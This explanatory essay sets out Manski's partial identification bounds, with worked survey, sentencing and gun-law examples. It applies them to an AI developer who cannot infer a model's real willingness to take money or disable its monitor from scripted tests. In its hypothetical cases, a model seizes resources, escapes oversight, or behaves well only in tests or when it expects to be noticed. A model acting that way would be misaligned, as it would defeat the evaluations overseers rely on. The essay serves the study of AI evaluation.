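# Partial identification and the law of decreasing credibility

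## What data can and cannot settle

Partial identification is a method of drawing conclusions from incomplete evidence. The analyst reports every value of a quantity that fits both the data and a stated list of assumptions, whereas the common practice is to add assumptions until a single value remains. The economist Charles Manski has developed the method since 1989, mostly for social questions such as the effects of schooling, welfare programmes and medical treatments. His maxim, the law of decreasing credibility, is that a conclusion deserves less belief the stronger its assumptions are. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, describes partial identification as mainstream in econometrics but still at the fringe of statistics, epidemiology and computer science.

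The method also applies to the question of how much a language model values money, computing power or freedom from oversight, and how often it would take them if it really could. Suppose a developer tests a model on 10,000 tasks before releasing it. 6,000 are ordinary work, such as fixing code or summarising documents. The other 4,000 are scripted scenes in which the model reads that it could move money into its own account or switch off the software that monitors it. The account and the monitor exist only in the text. The model takes the offer in 80 of these scenes, or 2% of them. It could not have gained anything or escaped anyone's correction in any of the 10,000 tasks.

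A model that accepts 2% of the offers in scripted tests would not necessarily accept 2% of real ones, because very different models could have produced the same record. One would accept 2% of all offers, scripted or real. Another treats the scripts as fiction and accepts a few of those offers, but would accept no real ones. A third also distinguishes scripts from reality, but refuses nearly all the scripted offers and would accept most real ones. A developer who answers "2%" is assuming that the model behaves the same way in both settings, which the test results cannot establish.

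### Sampling error and identification

Manski summarizes the logic of empirical inference as assumptions + data → conclusions. A pollster who questions 1,000 voters and announces a figure for the whole country assumes that the 1,000 resemble everyone else. That assumption is easy to defend if she drew them at random. The developer has seen scripted scenes and wants a conclusion about real ones, but even a random sample of scripts contains no real opportunities.

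More data would reduce one kind of error here and leave another unchanged. Sampling error arises because a finite sample differs by chance from the process that produced it. For example, another 4,000 scenes of the same kind might have given 70 takings, or 95. For 80 takings in 4,000 scenes, the usual 95% margin, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), is about 0.4 of a percentage point. With 400,000 scenes and the same rate it would be 0.04, and it approaches zero as the number of scenes grows. The developer would then know the scripted rate exactly but would have learned nothing more about the real one. This remaining ignorance is an identification problem, which more data of the same kind can't solve because it comes from the kind of data collected.

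In *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (1949), the economist Tjalling Koopmans first formally split inference into two steps. The first goes from observations to the probability distribution that produced them, and the second from that distribution to the behaviour the researcher cares about. To study the second step alone, he assumed that the researcher already knew the full distribution, which no finite sample allows, so any remaining uncertainty could not be sampling error.

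Koopmans's example is a market for a single good. An economist records the price and the quantity sold in each period. Each observation lies where a demand line crosses a supply line, and both lines shift for reasons she cannot see. Koopmans imagines a prankster who knows the true equations, adds two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation, and presents the sum as demand. If true demand falls by 2 tonnes for each extra dollar on the price, and true supply rises by 2 tonnes, the forged demand falls by only two thirds of a tonne. With a matching forgery for supply, the false pair fits every price and quantity that anyone could record, so no number of observations can distinguish it from the true pair.

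Outside knowledge can expose it. Suppose the good is a crop, and that rainfall affects how much farmers supply but has no direct effect on how much buyers want. Any mixture of the two equations now drags rainfall into the demand equation, where it does not belong. The forgery fails and a large enough sample fixes the true slope of demand. The assumption about rainfall did this, together with data on rainfall, and the result is only as good as the assumption. (If buyers eat less of the crop in wet weather, the economist has a precise wrong answer.)

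Missing survey answers cause the same problem in a more familiar form. A larger survey brings in more answers but also more refusals. Manski points out that a researcher who knows nothing about why people refuse cannot learn the population average exactly, however large the sample, so she needs better data.

The developer has a harder problem than the survey researcher, who has at least some answers of the right kind. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, treats the developer's problem as extrapolation "off the support", meaning beyond the range of conditions under which the sampling process can yield observations. The data will eventually contradict a theory that is wrong inside that range, but never one that is wrong only outside it. Manski calls this second kind of failure "inherently not detectable".

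Assuming that behaviour changes smoothly as conditions change does not help much either. Smoothness implies that conditions near enough to the tested ones produce nearly the same behaviour, but it does not define "near enough". A developer who argues that the scripts were very realistic faces this difficulty. Manski sees only two ways to choose between theories that agree on all the data: judge how plausible they are, or gather new data under conditions where their predictions differ. For the model in the example, the new data would have to come from real chances to take money or disable oversight, which a developer might hesitate to give it.

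### Regions and sharp bounds

Identification concerns what an analyst could learn about a quantity from unlimited data of a given kind, combined with stated assumptions. The set of values that fit both is the *identification region*, also called the identified set. Tamer's *Partial Identification in Econometrics* (2010) distinguishes three cases by how much the region excludes.

When only one value fits, the quantity is *point-identified*, like the slope of demand in Koopmans's market once rainfall data are included. When the region excludes no logically possible value, the quantity is *unidentified*. Without the rainfall data, for example, the slope of demand could be any downward slope. A quantity between these extremes is *partially identified*. If a club has 100 members, and 60 favour a new rule, 30 oppose it and 10 keep silent, then the share in favour is between 60% and 70%.

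An identification region differs from a confidence interval, which expresses sampling error. A confidence interval for a point-identified quantity shrinks towards a single value as the sample grows, but the region for the club stays at 60% to 70% until the silent members answer or someone makes an assumption about them. Analysts often have to account for sampling error as well, because they must estimate the ends of a region from finite samples. The data don't support the middle of a region more than any other point in it, so the club's records give no reason to prefer 65% to 61%.

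A bound is *sharp* if nobody could narrow it without more data or more assumptions. "Between 0% and 100%" is true of the club but not sharp. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, uses the term "outer region" for a set that contains every value that fits but may also contain some that don't. Such a set wastes information, but it is often easier to compute and sometimes good enough. Even experts can miss the sharp bound. In 1989 James Robins, who became a leading figure in causal inference, derived bounds for trials in which some patients don't take their assigned treatment. Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl later found tighter ones for the same setting, as *Nonparametric bounds for causal effects in imperfect randomized experiments* (2020) recounts.

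A wide bound can still settle a practical question. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (Richardson and Rotnitzky, 2014) traces Robins's interest in causation to workers' compensation cases, where lawyers asked him whether it was "more probable than not" that chemicals at work had caused a worker's illness or death. Robins and Sander Greenland proved in 1989 that epidemiological data do not point-identify this probability, even when exposed and unexposed workers are otherwise comparable. But if the exposure never benefits anyone, the probability lies between max[0, (f₁ − f₀)/f₁] and 1, where f₁ and f₀ measure the frequency of death at the time in question among exposed and unexposed workers. If such deaths were three times as frequent among the exposed, the probability is at least two thirds, so the answer to the lawyers' question is yes whether the exact figure is 70% or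 99%.

### Early bounds and the turn around 1990

Bounds of this kind are much older than their name. In 1934 the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch studied a straight-line relation between two quantities that researchers can measure only with error. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true values, and the two measured quantities x₁ and x₂ rise together, the true slope lies between cov(x₁, x₂)/var(x₂) and var(x₁)/cov(x₁, x₂). Frisch saw, as Tamer notes, that the data give no reason to prefer any value between these limits. In 1951 the probability theorist Maurice Fréchet showed what the separate distributions of two variables imply about their joint distribution. For example, if 70% of households own a car and 60% own their home, then between 30% and 60% own both. In 1953 the sociologists Duncan and Davis derived similar bounds on how characteristics go together in individuals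 when researchers have only group totals. The statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey reviewed Alfred Kinsey's survey of male sexual behaviour for the American Statistical Association in *Statistical problems of the Kinsey report* (1954). They suggested that analysts take into account the largest error that missing answers could cause, but in 1977 Cochran judged the resulting figures too large to be useful.

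Most researchers who considered bounds seem to have shared his view. Tamer quotes the economist Marc Nerlove, who in 1965 called the lack of a unique estimate the "fundamental defect" of one early bounding study. Robins in 1989 and Manski in 1990 independently derived bounds on the average effect of a treatment when nobody knows how people came to receive it. For an outcome that either happens or does not, the effect could lie anywhere from −1 to 1. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) notes that these bounds cut that range in half but always include zero, so without further assumptions they never show whether a treatment helps or harms. Manski took this result, which might seem to support Cochran, as a starting point, and from 1989 on he studied how much each added assumption would narrow the bounds. His 1992 paper suggests why such simple results took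 so long to appear. Social scientists did not yet know that they could estimate a regression without assuming a formula for it, and they were fixed on single answers. They also knew that missing data make it impossible to bound the average of a quantity with no upper or lower limit, and wrongly concluded that they could learn nothing about anything else. The term "partial identification" came into common use only in the early 2000s.

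### Resources, autonomy and real opportunities

Applying partial identification to an AI system requires specifying the quantity to be bounded. *Resources* are things a system could use for many ends, such as money, computing power, access to accounts or influence over people. *Autonomy* is the system's freedom to act without human correction, limits or shutdown. A *real opportunity* is a situation in which the system could actually gain resources or autonomy, rather than a test that only depicts one.

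Whether an opportunity is real depends on the facts of the situation, not on what the system or its developer believes. If engineers leave a live internet connection open in a test environment they think they have sealed, the test may contain a real opportunity even though everyone involved thinks it is an exercise. Likewise, a scripted opportunity is not real even if it completely fools the model. The model's beliefs matter a great deal for predicting what it will do, but they belong among the assumptions that might justify extending a conclusion from tests to real cases.

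The *take-up rate* is the share of real opportunities in which a system would take the resources or autonomy on offer. Its *valuation* is how much it prefers having them to other outcomes, as far as preferences describe its choices at all. A system might strongly prefer to have more computing power and still decline it nearly every time because it expects its operators to notice. A low take-up rate is therefore compatible with a high valuation, and bounding one does not by itself bound the other. In the example of the 10,000 tasks, the developer has neither bound. Without an assumption that connects scripted scenes to real opportunities, the identification region for the take-up rate runs from 0% to 100%, and even ten million scripts would not narrow it.

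The argument starts with the bounds an analyst can get without any assumptions about the unobserved cases. It then covers the assumptions that narrow those bounds, followed by the law of decreasing credibility and the objections to it. Results from economics and computer science come next, because they show exactly which assumptions a prediction needs. Economists have long studied how to predict choices among options that nobody has yet offered, a problem closely related to the AI question, and computer scientists have studied it for trained agents in new environments. The argument then turns to questions specific to AI systems: whether such a system has valuations to bound, what could link its behaviour in tests to its behaviour in real opportunities, and how much more we can learn from evidence about its goals and internal workings. It ends with decisions, since a developer has to release,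 restrict or withhold a model even if the bounds stay wide.

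## Worst-case bounds

A worst-case bound is the range of values a quantity could take if the analyst assumes nothing about the unobserved cases beyond their logical limits. Manski (1989) derived it for data with missing outcomes in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*. In his example, as Molinari retells it, researchers interview a random sample of homeless people and return six months later to learn who has a home, but they can locate only some of them. The people they can't find may have moved into flats or may still be homeless in another city.

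### Missing answers

Suppose a city asks a random sample of residents whether they would use a new tram line. 80% answer, and 30% of those say yes. The law of total probability splits the share of all residents who would use the tram into a part from those who answer and a part from those who stay silent:

P(yes) = P(yes | answers) × P(answers) + P(yes | silent) × P(silent)

P(yes) = 0.30 × 0.80 + P(yes | silent) × 0.20

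The survey supplies every number on the right except P(yes | silent), which could be anything from 0 to 1. The share in the whole city is 24% if none of the silent residents would use the tram and 44% if all of them would. Every value in between is also possible, so the identification region runs from 24% to 44%, and the bound is sharp.

In general, the lower end is P(yes | answers) × P(answers), and the upper end is that number plus P(silent). The width is therefore P(silent), the share of missing cases. The respondents' answers move the region up or down but don't affect its width. If 90% of them had said yes, it would run from 72% to 92%. Sample size does not appear in the formula, so a survey of a million residents with the same response rate and the same share of yes answers would still give 24% to 44%.

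Response rates can be far below 80%. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) discuss a May 2024 US election poll in which 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump. The response rate was below 1.4%, so his support in the whole population could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. Using 54.4% as an estimate of that support relies almost entirely on the assumption that nonrespondents resemble respondents.

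The same reasoning bounds averages. If residents rate the city's buses from 0 to 10 and 20% don't reply, the region for the average rating is 2 points wide, the length of the scale times the share of missing cases.

Several quantities cannot always reach their upper bounds at the same time. Suppose 30% of the respondents say yes to the tram, 50% say no and 20% are unsure. The sharp bounds are then 24% to 44% for yes, 40% to 60% for no and 16% to 36% for unsure. The three shares cannot all be at their upper bounds, because they would add up to 140%. Each resident who did not respond can count toward only one of the three answers.

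### Assumptions that remain

This bound requires several assumptions, although economists often call it the "no-assumptions" bound. It requires none about why people don't respond or how they would have answered.

The sample has to represent the population. If the city drew its sample from an address list that omits 10% of residents, the range of 24% to 44% applies only to people on the list. The city has no answers from the other 10%, so the range for the whole city is 21.6% to 49.6%.

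The bounds also assume that the answers are correct. If up to 5% of the respondents gave the wrong answer, the range widens to between 20% and 48%. Similarly, an AI developer's log is wrong if it records a refusal but the model took the money by a route the log did not cover.

Finally, the outcome needs known limits, which a yes-or-no answer has but wealth does not. Suppose 99% of a city's residents report their wealth and the other 1% refuse. If there is no ceiling on what the refusers might own, there is no upper bound on the city's average wealth. If there is also no limit to their debts, the average could be any number.

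The median is much less sensitive to missing answers than the mean. With 80% of residents answering, the city's median wealth lies between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles of the wealth that respondents report. The lower bound assumes that every nonrespondent is poorer than every respondent. Nonrespondents then make up the poorest 20% of the city, and respondents make up the other 30% of its poorer half. That 30% is 30/80, or 37.5%, of all respondents. The upper bound assumes that every nonrespondent is richer than every respondent, which gives 50/80, or 62.5%. Molinari shows that such bounds on the median rule out some values whenever more than half the population answers, even if the outcome is unbounded. An analyst who can choose what to report may therefore do better with a median than with a mean.

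### Sampling error around a bound

Manski's *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003) estimates a region by replacing the population shares in the formula with sample shares. Suppose the city asked 1,000 residents, 800 answered and 240 said yes. The estimated ends are 24% and 44%, with standard errors of about 1.4 and 1.6 percentage points. Researchers can design a 95% confidence interval to cover either the whole region or only the true share. Imbens and Manski's *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (2004) showed that covering only the true share takes a shorter interval, because the true share cannot be near both ends of a wide region. If it is close to 44%, the estimated lower end will almost never be above it, so the researcher can allow the whole 5% risk of error at the upper end. She doesn't know which end is closer to the true share, so she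 extends both, but by 1.645 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96. The resulting interval is 21.8% to 46.6%, compared with 21.4% to 47.1% for one that covers the whole region.

This shortcut fails if nearly everyone answers. The region is then so narrow that the true share is close to both ends, and a 95% interval may contain it only about 90% of the time. Imbens and Manski therefore raise the multiplier from 1.645 towards 1.96 as the region shrinks. Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that their final result depended on an unstated condition about how precisely the region's width can be estimated, and proposed alternatives. The refinement hardly matters for the tram, where sampling error adds less than three points at either end of a region 20 points wide.

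### Effects of treatments

Any study of a treatment's effect has missing outcomes. If a patient takes a drug, we can't observe what would have happened without it, and vice versa. Manski (1990) applied worst-case reasoning to this problem in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*.

Manski and the criminologist Daniel Nagin later studied 13,197 juvenile offenders in Utah between 1970 and 1974. In *Manski Bounds*, Tabarrok (2008) uses their figures to show the calculation. Judges sent 11% of the offenders to residential treatment, and 77% of those reoffended within two years, compared with 59% of the rest. The judges may have sent the worst cases to residential treatment, so the difference of 18 percentage points may not be the effect of the treatment.

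How many would have reoffended if the judges had sent everyone to residential treatment? For a treatment t and an outcome between 0 and 1, the average outcome if everybody received t lies between

E(y | received t) × P(received t)

and the same number plus P(did not receive t). This is the tram formula again, with people who received something else in place of the silent residents. For residential treatment the lower end is 0.77 × 0.11, or 8.5%, and adding the 89% who went elsewhere gives 97.5%. If nobody had gone to residential treatment, the share would be at least 0.59 × 0.89, or 52.5%, and at most 63.5%. The region is much narrower because the judges' actual decisions came much closer to this policy.

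The average treatment effect is the difference between the two averages. Its lowest possible value is 8.5% − 63.5%, a fall of 55 percentage points, and its highest is 97.5% − 52.5%, a rise of 45 points. (Tabarrok gives −0.56 to 0.44, presumably because the published inputs are rounded.) The data are thus compatible with the treatment causing either a large fall or a large rise in crime.

The region for the difference has a width of exactly 1 because its width is the sum of the widths of two other regions. The region for "everyone treated" is as wide as the untreated share, here 0.89, and the region for "no one treated" is as wide as the treated share, here 0.11. Everybody belongs to one group or the other, so the two shares add up to 1. With three or more treatments, the widths add up to more than 1 because some people received neither of the two that the analyst is comparing. If 30% received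 one and 20% the other, the region for the difference has a width of 1.5.

The region always contains zero because records that show each person under only one treatment cannot, on their own, exclude the possibility that the treatment made no difference to anyone. Every young offender in Utah might have behaved the same way under either sentence, and the court records would look just as they do. A perfectly run randomised trial avoids this problem because chance alone decides which outcome is missing for whom.

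These bounds rely on the tram survey's assumptions and on one more, that each person's outcome depends only on his own treatment. That may well be false for juvenile offenders. A teenager in a residential facility isn't at home to recruit his friends, so sending him there could change whether they reoffend.

### Options nobody has observed

Suppose Utah had also considered a wilderness camp, but no judge had ever sent anyone there. The share of offenders sent to the camp is zero, so the first term of the formula vanishes and the second covers everyone. The reoffending rate if everyone were sent to the camp could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Records on 13 million offenders would not narrow this range, because none of them went to the camp.

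Data on a familiar option can still bound the difference between it and an untried one. If every offender received the ordinary sentence and 60% reoffended, then switching them all to the camp would change the rate by somewhere between −60 and +40 percentage points. The records establish the 60% starting point but add no information about the camp.

Any option that nobody has ever made available is in this position. So is the developer who has tested a model only in scripted scenes, since she has observed no real opportunities.

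Her position would improve once real opportunities occurred, but how much would depend on how she learned about them. Suppose a deployed model meets 50,000 real opportunities in a year, and the developer finds out what it did in 500 of them. It took the resources in 10 of those. If she drew the 500 at random, she can estimate the year's take-up rate at 2%, with a margin of about 1.2 percentage points. If she heard of them through customer complaints or chance discoveries, she has no reason to think the other 49,500 were similar, so she can conclude only that the rate lies between 0.02% and 99.02%.

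### Whether machine learning can fill the gap

It might seem that a sufficiently capable learning system would find a way past all this. Dominitz and Manski, in the May 2026 revision of their paper, see no sign that machine learning in its current form will do so. Their argument has five premises:

1. Intelligence, for someone making a decision under uncertainty, is the ability to work out which states of the world are realistically possible. A person who excludes some without good grounds falls short of it, and so does one who ignores credible information and excludes nothing.
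2. When data are missing, only a different kind of data or assumptions about the missing cases can reduce the possibilities.
3. Machine-learning researchers mostly treat missing data as statisticians long have. They delete incomplete cases, fill the gaps with artificial values or reweight the cases they have, and so assume, openly or not, that the missing cases resemble the observed ones.
4. Recording more variables about each case does not generally make that assumption credible. It can hold when the analyst compares people of the same age, for example, and fail when she compares people of the same age and occupation.
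5. Machine-learning research has paid much more attention to the quantity of data than to its quality, which makes artificial values even less reliable.

Dominitz and Manski conclude that machines of the current type will not develop credible assumptions about missing data better than humans do. They expect some practitioners to disagree, and trace that optimism partly to the statistician Leo Breiman, who wrote in 2001 that having many variables could be a "blessing". They reply that prediction gets harder as variables multiply unless the true relationship has a convenient structure, so deep learning also needs an assumption. For example, the relationship might be built from a few simple functions that each depend on a few variables. They concede that AI may one day arrive at a "new paradigm" that no human can now imagine, and that companies may have unpublished methods.

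Their premise about current practice is a little too strong. They report finding no machine-learning work that uses weak assumptions and accepts a range as the answer, but *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023), a study of how conferences match reviewers to papers, uses Manski's bounds, two sets of assumptions that narrow them, and the confidence intervals of Imbens and Manski. Such work therefore exists in computing research, although one example doesn't show that it is common.

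A bigger weakness is that the argument uses evidence about how researchers fill gaps in their datasets to draw a conclusion about what the resulting systems can do. A language model whose developers handled missing data badly might still calculate the range for the tram survey correctly, or suggest a plausible reason why some residents didn't answer. Finding out whether it would do this better than an econometrician would require experiments, not a review of imputation methods.

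The best reply to Dominitz and Manski is that they are right that only different data or further assumptions can help, but a machine might be good at obtaining both. An automated system could call back the 200 residents who did not answer the tram survey. If 100 of them responded and 40 said yes, the region would shrink from 24%–44% to 28%–38%. The system might also search old surveys for evidence on how late responders differ from early ones, which would support an assumption about the 100 who still had not answered. It might do both faster and more cheaply than any polling firm.

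But the bound is sharp, so no reasoner, human or artificial, can get a range narrower than 24% to 44% from the original answers alone. The reply therefore works only where new data can be collected. A persistent caller can ask the silent residents for their opinions about the tram. Until a judge sends someone to the wilderness camp, however, there are no results there to collect, and a machine can base its predictions only on assumptions.

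## Assumptions that narrow the bounds

To narrow the tram survey's range of 24% to 44% without new data, the city has to assume something about the residents who did not respond. Molinari describes the usual procedure, in which researchers start from the data alone, then add assumptions step by step and report how each one changes the bounds. Ho and Rosen (2015) write in *Partial Identification in Applied Research* that applied economists who use bounds often work this way.

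### Assumptions about missing answers

Answers are *missing at random* if whether a resident responds is statistically independent of what the response would be. Silent residents would then say yes exactly as often as respondents do, so P(yes | silent) is 0.30:

P(yes) = 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.30

If nonrespondents are assumed to have the same distribution of answers as respondents, the range of 24% to 44% shrinks to a single value, 30%. Manski considers this assumption rarely credible except in an ideal randomised experiment, where every participant complies and nobody drops out. In the tram survey, it would fail if people who always drive were less inclined to answer questions about public transport.

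Pollsters often assume instead that answers are missing at random within groups, such as age bands. Suppose half the residents are under 40. In this group, 70% respond, and 40% of those respondents say yes. Among older residents, 90% respond, and about 22% of those respondents say yes. Overall, 80% of residents still respond, and 30% of respondents say yes. But if residents who don't respond resemble respondents in their own age group, the share for the whole city is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 22%, or 31%. The survey cannot show whether 30%, 31% or neither is right.

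A *bounded-variation assumption* lets silent residents differ from respondents, but only by a stated amount δ:

|P(yes | silent) − P(yes | answers)| ≤ δ

If the city sets δ at 10 percentage points, between 20% and 40% of the silent residents would say yes. The lower end of the region is 0.24 + 0.20 × 0.20, or 28%, and the upper end is 0.24 + 0.40 × 0.20, or 32%. A 10-point difference moves the total by 2 points because the silent residents are a fifth of the population. With δ at zero, the assumption gives the same answer as missing at random. As δ grows, the region widens to the worst-case bounds. The lower end reaches 24% when δ is 30 points, and the upper end reaches 44% when δ is 70 points.

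A *monotonicity assumption* specifies the direction of a difference but not its size. The city might argue that people without cars move house more often and are harder to reach, so silent residents would say yes at least as often as respondents. P(yes | silent) then lies between 0.30 and 1, and the region runs from 30% to 44%. Another planner might think people ignored the survey because they had no interest in the tram, so she would make the opposite assumption and get 24% to 30%. Both arguments sound reasonable, and the only value compatible with both is 30%.

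An analyst can also combine assumptions. If silent residents would say yes at least as often as respondents, but at most 10 percentage points more often, the region is 30% to 32%.

### Instrumental variables

An *instrumental variable* is an observed characteristic that sorts people into groups assumed to have the same distribution of outcomes, or at least the same average outcome. The groups may still differ in which outcomes are missing. Each group has its own worst-case region, and the true value must lie where all the regions overlap. Economists call this overlap an *intersection bound*.

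In Manski's example, a researcher has data on the patients of three clinicians and wants to know the probability of survival. The worst-case bounds are 0.4 to 0.7 for the first clinician's patients, 0.2 to 0.6 for the second's and 0.5 to 1 for the third's. If all three groups have the same probability of survival, it lies between 0.5 and 0.6. The lower limit comes from the third clinician, whose bounds are the widest, and the upper limit comes from the second. The first clinician's bounds are the narrowest but don't affect the result, which depends on where the bounds lie as well as how wide they are.

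This result would be invalid if the hospital sent its sickest patients to one of the three. Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by assigning people to groups at random. Suppose the city had randomly split residents between two interviewers, one of whom got answers from 90% of her half and the other from 70% of his. In each half, 30% of the respondents said yes. The worst-case region is 27% to 37% for her half and 21% to 51% for his. Because the split was random, the share who would say yes is the same in both halves, apart from sampling error. The share in the whole city therefore lies between 27% and 37%, a range half as wide as the original. The city still has to assume that neither interviewer influenced the answers.

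### Assumptions that data can refute

Worst-case regions sometimes do not overlap. If the two interviewers' results had given 15% to 25% and 30% to 60%, no single share could lie in both ranges, and the city would know that at least one of its assumptions was false. Perhaps the assignment was not random, or one interviewer talked people into saying yes. An overlap is much weaker evidence that the assumptions are true, since groups with different opinions can easily have overlapping regions.

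Molinari distinguishes refutable assumptions, which some possible data would contradict, from non-refutable ones. In the tram survey, missing at random is non-refutable because, whatever the respondents say, the silent residents might have said yes at the same rate. The 10-point limit and both monotonicity assumptions are non-refutable for the same reason. A city that adopts one of these assumptions has to support it with evidence from outside the survey, such as follow-up calls to some of the silent residents.

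Assumptions that are non-refutable separately can still be refutable together. Suppose the city assumes both that answers are missing at random within each interviewer's half of the sample and that the two halves have the same opinions. The two interviewers' respondents should then say yes about equally often. If 22% of one interviewer's respondents and 40% of the other's said yes, and the sample was large, at least one of the assumptions would have to be false, but the survey would not show which.

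### Breakdown points

An analyst who cannot defend any particular value of δ can instead start from a conclusion and find the weakest assumptions that support it, as Masten and Poirier (2017) do in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*.

Suppose the tram company can use shorter trams if fewer than 35% of residents would ride. Under bounded variation, the upper end of the region is 30% + 0.20 × δ, which stays below 35% if δ is less than 25 points. The *breakdown point* of the claim "below 35%" is therefore 25 points. The claim is false only if at least 55% of the silent residents would say yes, compared with 30% of the respondents. Someone who does not believe that the two groups are alike might still think such a large gap unlikely.

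A stronger claim breaks down at a smaller difference between the groups. "Below 31%" holds as long as the groups differ by less than 5 points, while "below 29%" fails even if they are identical. "Below 45%" holds however much they differ, because the worst case is 44%.

Masten and Poirier trace the idea to a 1959 paper on smoking and lung cancer by the statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues. Cornfield's group asked how closely a hidden trait would have to be connected with smoking to explain the whole association between smoking and lung cancer if smoking were harmless. Joel Horowitz and Manski gave the first formal definition in 1995, for data in which an unknown share of the observations come from the wrong population. Their breakdown point is the largest such share at which the data still exclude some logically possible value. Jörg Stoye later extended the definition to any claim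 about the quantity of interest.

With two doubtful assumptions, the breakdown point becomes a curve, which Masten and Poirier call a breakdown frontier. Suppose the tram company also worries that up to e percent of respondents answered wrongly. Then the true yes share could be as high as 30% + e among respondents and 30% + e + 0.20 × δ in the whole city. The claim "below 35%" holds as long as e + 0.20 × δ is less than 5 points. If every answer is correct, the silent residents may differ from the respondents by almost 25 points. If 3% of the answers may be wrong, that limit falls to 10 points, and if 5% may be wrong, the claim fails even if the two groups are alike.

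Masten and Poirier applied the method to a study of how having been a child soldier in northern Uganda affects adult wages. They assumed random assignment, meaning that chance determined who became a soldier, and rank invariance, meaning that soldiering may change people's wages but not their wage ranking. When random assignment held exactly, their conclusions still held under fairly large departures from rank invariance. With even small departures from random assignment, the conclusions became much more sensitive to both assumptions. A researcher with limited time should therefore investigate how the rebels got their recruits before investigating whether soldiering changed wage rankings.

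### How judges choose sentences

Manski and Nagin (1998), in *Bounding Disagreements about Treatment Effects*, used the Utah records to show how reasonable people could disagree about residential treatment. The worst-case region ran from a 55-point fall in reoffending to a 45-point rise. To narrow it, they considered two accounts of how judges decide. Both are monotonicity assumptions, because they specify which of two reoffending rates is higher but not by how much.

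Under *outcome optimisation*, judges choose whichever sentence makes an offender less likely to reoffend, and their predictions are right on average. Of the offenders in residential treatment, 77% reoffended, so at least 77% would have reoffended under the ordinary sentence. Residential treatment therefore lowered this group's reoffending rate by between 0 and 23 percentage points. Of the offenders who got the ordinary sentence, 59% reoffended, and residential treatment would have raised their rate by between 0 and 41 points. The two groups make up 11% and 89% of all offenders, so the average effect of residential treatment lies between −0.23 × 0.11 and 0.41 × 0.89, or from a fall of 2.5 points to a rise of 36.5.

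Under *skimming*, judges send the offenders with the highest risk to residential treatment, whether or not it helps them. They may want to punish these offenders, or to avoid blame if one of them commits another crime. If both groups had received the same sentence, whichever it was, the residential group would then have reoffended at least as often as the others. So if the others had also gone to residential treatment, at most 77% of them would have reoffended, instead of the 59% who did. If the residential group had received the ordinary sentence, at least 59% would have reoffended, instead of the 77% who did. Residential treatment therefore raises reoffending by at most 18 points in either group. Skimming does not reduce the largest possible benefit, so the region runs from a fall of 55 points to a rise of 18.

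Manski and Nagin also divided the offenders by how often the authorities had previously referred them to the juvenile justice system, and used the court district as an instrumental variable. They assumed that similar offenders respond to treatment in the same way in every district, although judges in different districts have different sentencing habits. Tabarrok reproduces the results, shown here as the effect of residential treatment on the reoffending rate in percentage points:

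| Earlier referrals | Offenders | Worst case | Optimisation | Skimming | Optimisation and districts | Skimming and districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,406 | −48 to +52 | −2 to +50 | −48 to +9 | +6 to +46 | −43 to +3 |
| One | 2,719 | −65 to +35 | −3 to +26 | −65 to +7 | +7 to +19 | −59 to −8 |
| Two or more | 3,072 | −65 to +35 | −4 to +13 | −65 to +2 | +2 to +6 | −62 to −11 |

For offenders with two or more earlier referrals, residential treatment raises reoffending by 2 to 6 points if judges optimise and lowers it by 11 to 62 points if they skim. The court records are consistent with both accounts of the judges' behaviour. Tabarrok concludes that the results depend much more on the assumptions about judges than on the data. To choose between them, a researcher would have to find out how the judges made their decisions, for example by interviewing them or reading their stated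 reasons. The judges may also have meant well but predicted badly, in which case neither account would be right.

Later research relied less on assumptions about judges' motives. Rose and Shemtov (2021) studied points at which sentencing rules change abruptly, so that offenders with nearly identical records face very different chances of prison. They assume that offenders just above and just below a threshold are alike, which is easier to examine than an assumption about judges' motives. They estimate that a year of incarceration makes a new arrest within five years of sentencing 6.65 percentage points less likely. This does not settle the question about Utah, since prison is a different treatment and people have fewer chances to reoffend while they are locked up.

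### Right-to-carry laws

A right-to-carry law requires the authorities to let any gun owner who meets basic conditions carry a concealed handgun. In 1997 John Lott and David Mustard found that such laws reduced every category of violent crime by 5% to 8%. In 2011 Abhay Aneja, John Donohue and Alexandria Zhang made seemingly minor changes to the model and data, and found almost no effect on murder but an increase of 20% to 30% in other violent crimes. Durlauf, Navarro and Rivers (2015) varied the modelling assumptions systematically and found that the estimates changed substantially with every kind of assumption they examined.

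*How Do Right-to-Carry Laws Affect Crime Rates?* (Manski and Pepper 2015; journal version 2018) shows how this can happen with four numbers. Virginia adopted a right-to-carry law in 1989, and Maryland did not. Between 1988 and 1990, the murder rate per 100,000 people rose from 7.75 to 8.81 in Virginia and from 9.63 to 11.55 in Maryland. The law's effect on Virginia's 1990 murder rate is the difference between 8.81 and the rate Virginia would have had without the law, which nobody can observe.

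Researchers usually estimate what would have happened without a law by assuming that something stayed the same. If Virginia's murder rate would not have changed after 1988 without the law, the law added 1.06 murders per 100,000. If Virginia would have had the same rate as Maryland in 1990, the law prevented 2.74. Difference-in-differences, a popular method, assumes that the two states' rates would have changed by the same amount. Virginia's rate would then have risen by 1.92, to 9.67, and the law prevented 0.86. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, calls this last assumption questionable. At most one of the three assumptions can be exactly true, and perhaps none is.

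Manski and Pepper replace each equality with a bounded-variation assumption. For example, if Virginia's 1990 rate without the law would have been within 2 of its 1988 level, it would have been between 5.75 and 9.75. The effect of the law is then between −0.94 and +3.06, so its direction is unknown. Each unit of permitted variation extends the bounds by one unit in each direction, so the breakdown point for the direction of the effect equals the size of the original estimate. It is 1.06 for the comparison over time, 2.74 for the comparison between states and 0.86 for difference-in-differences.

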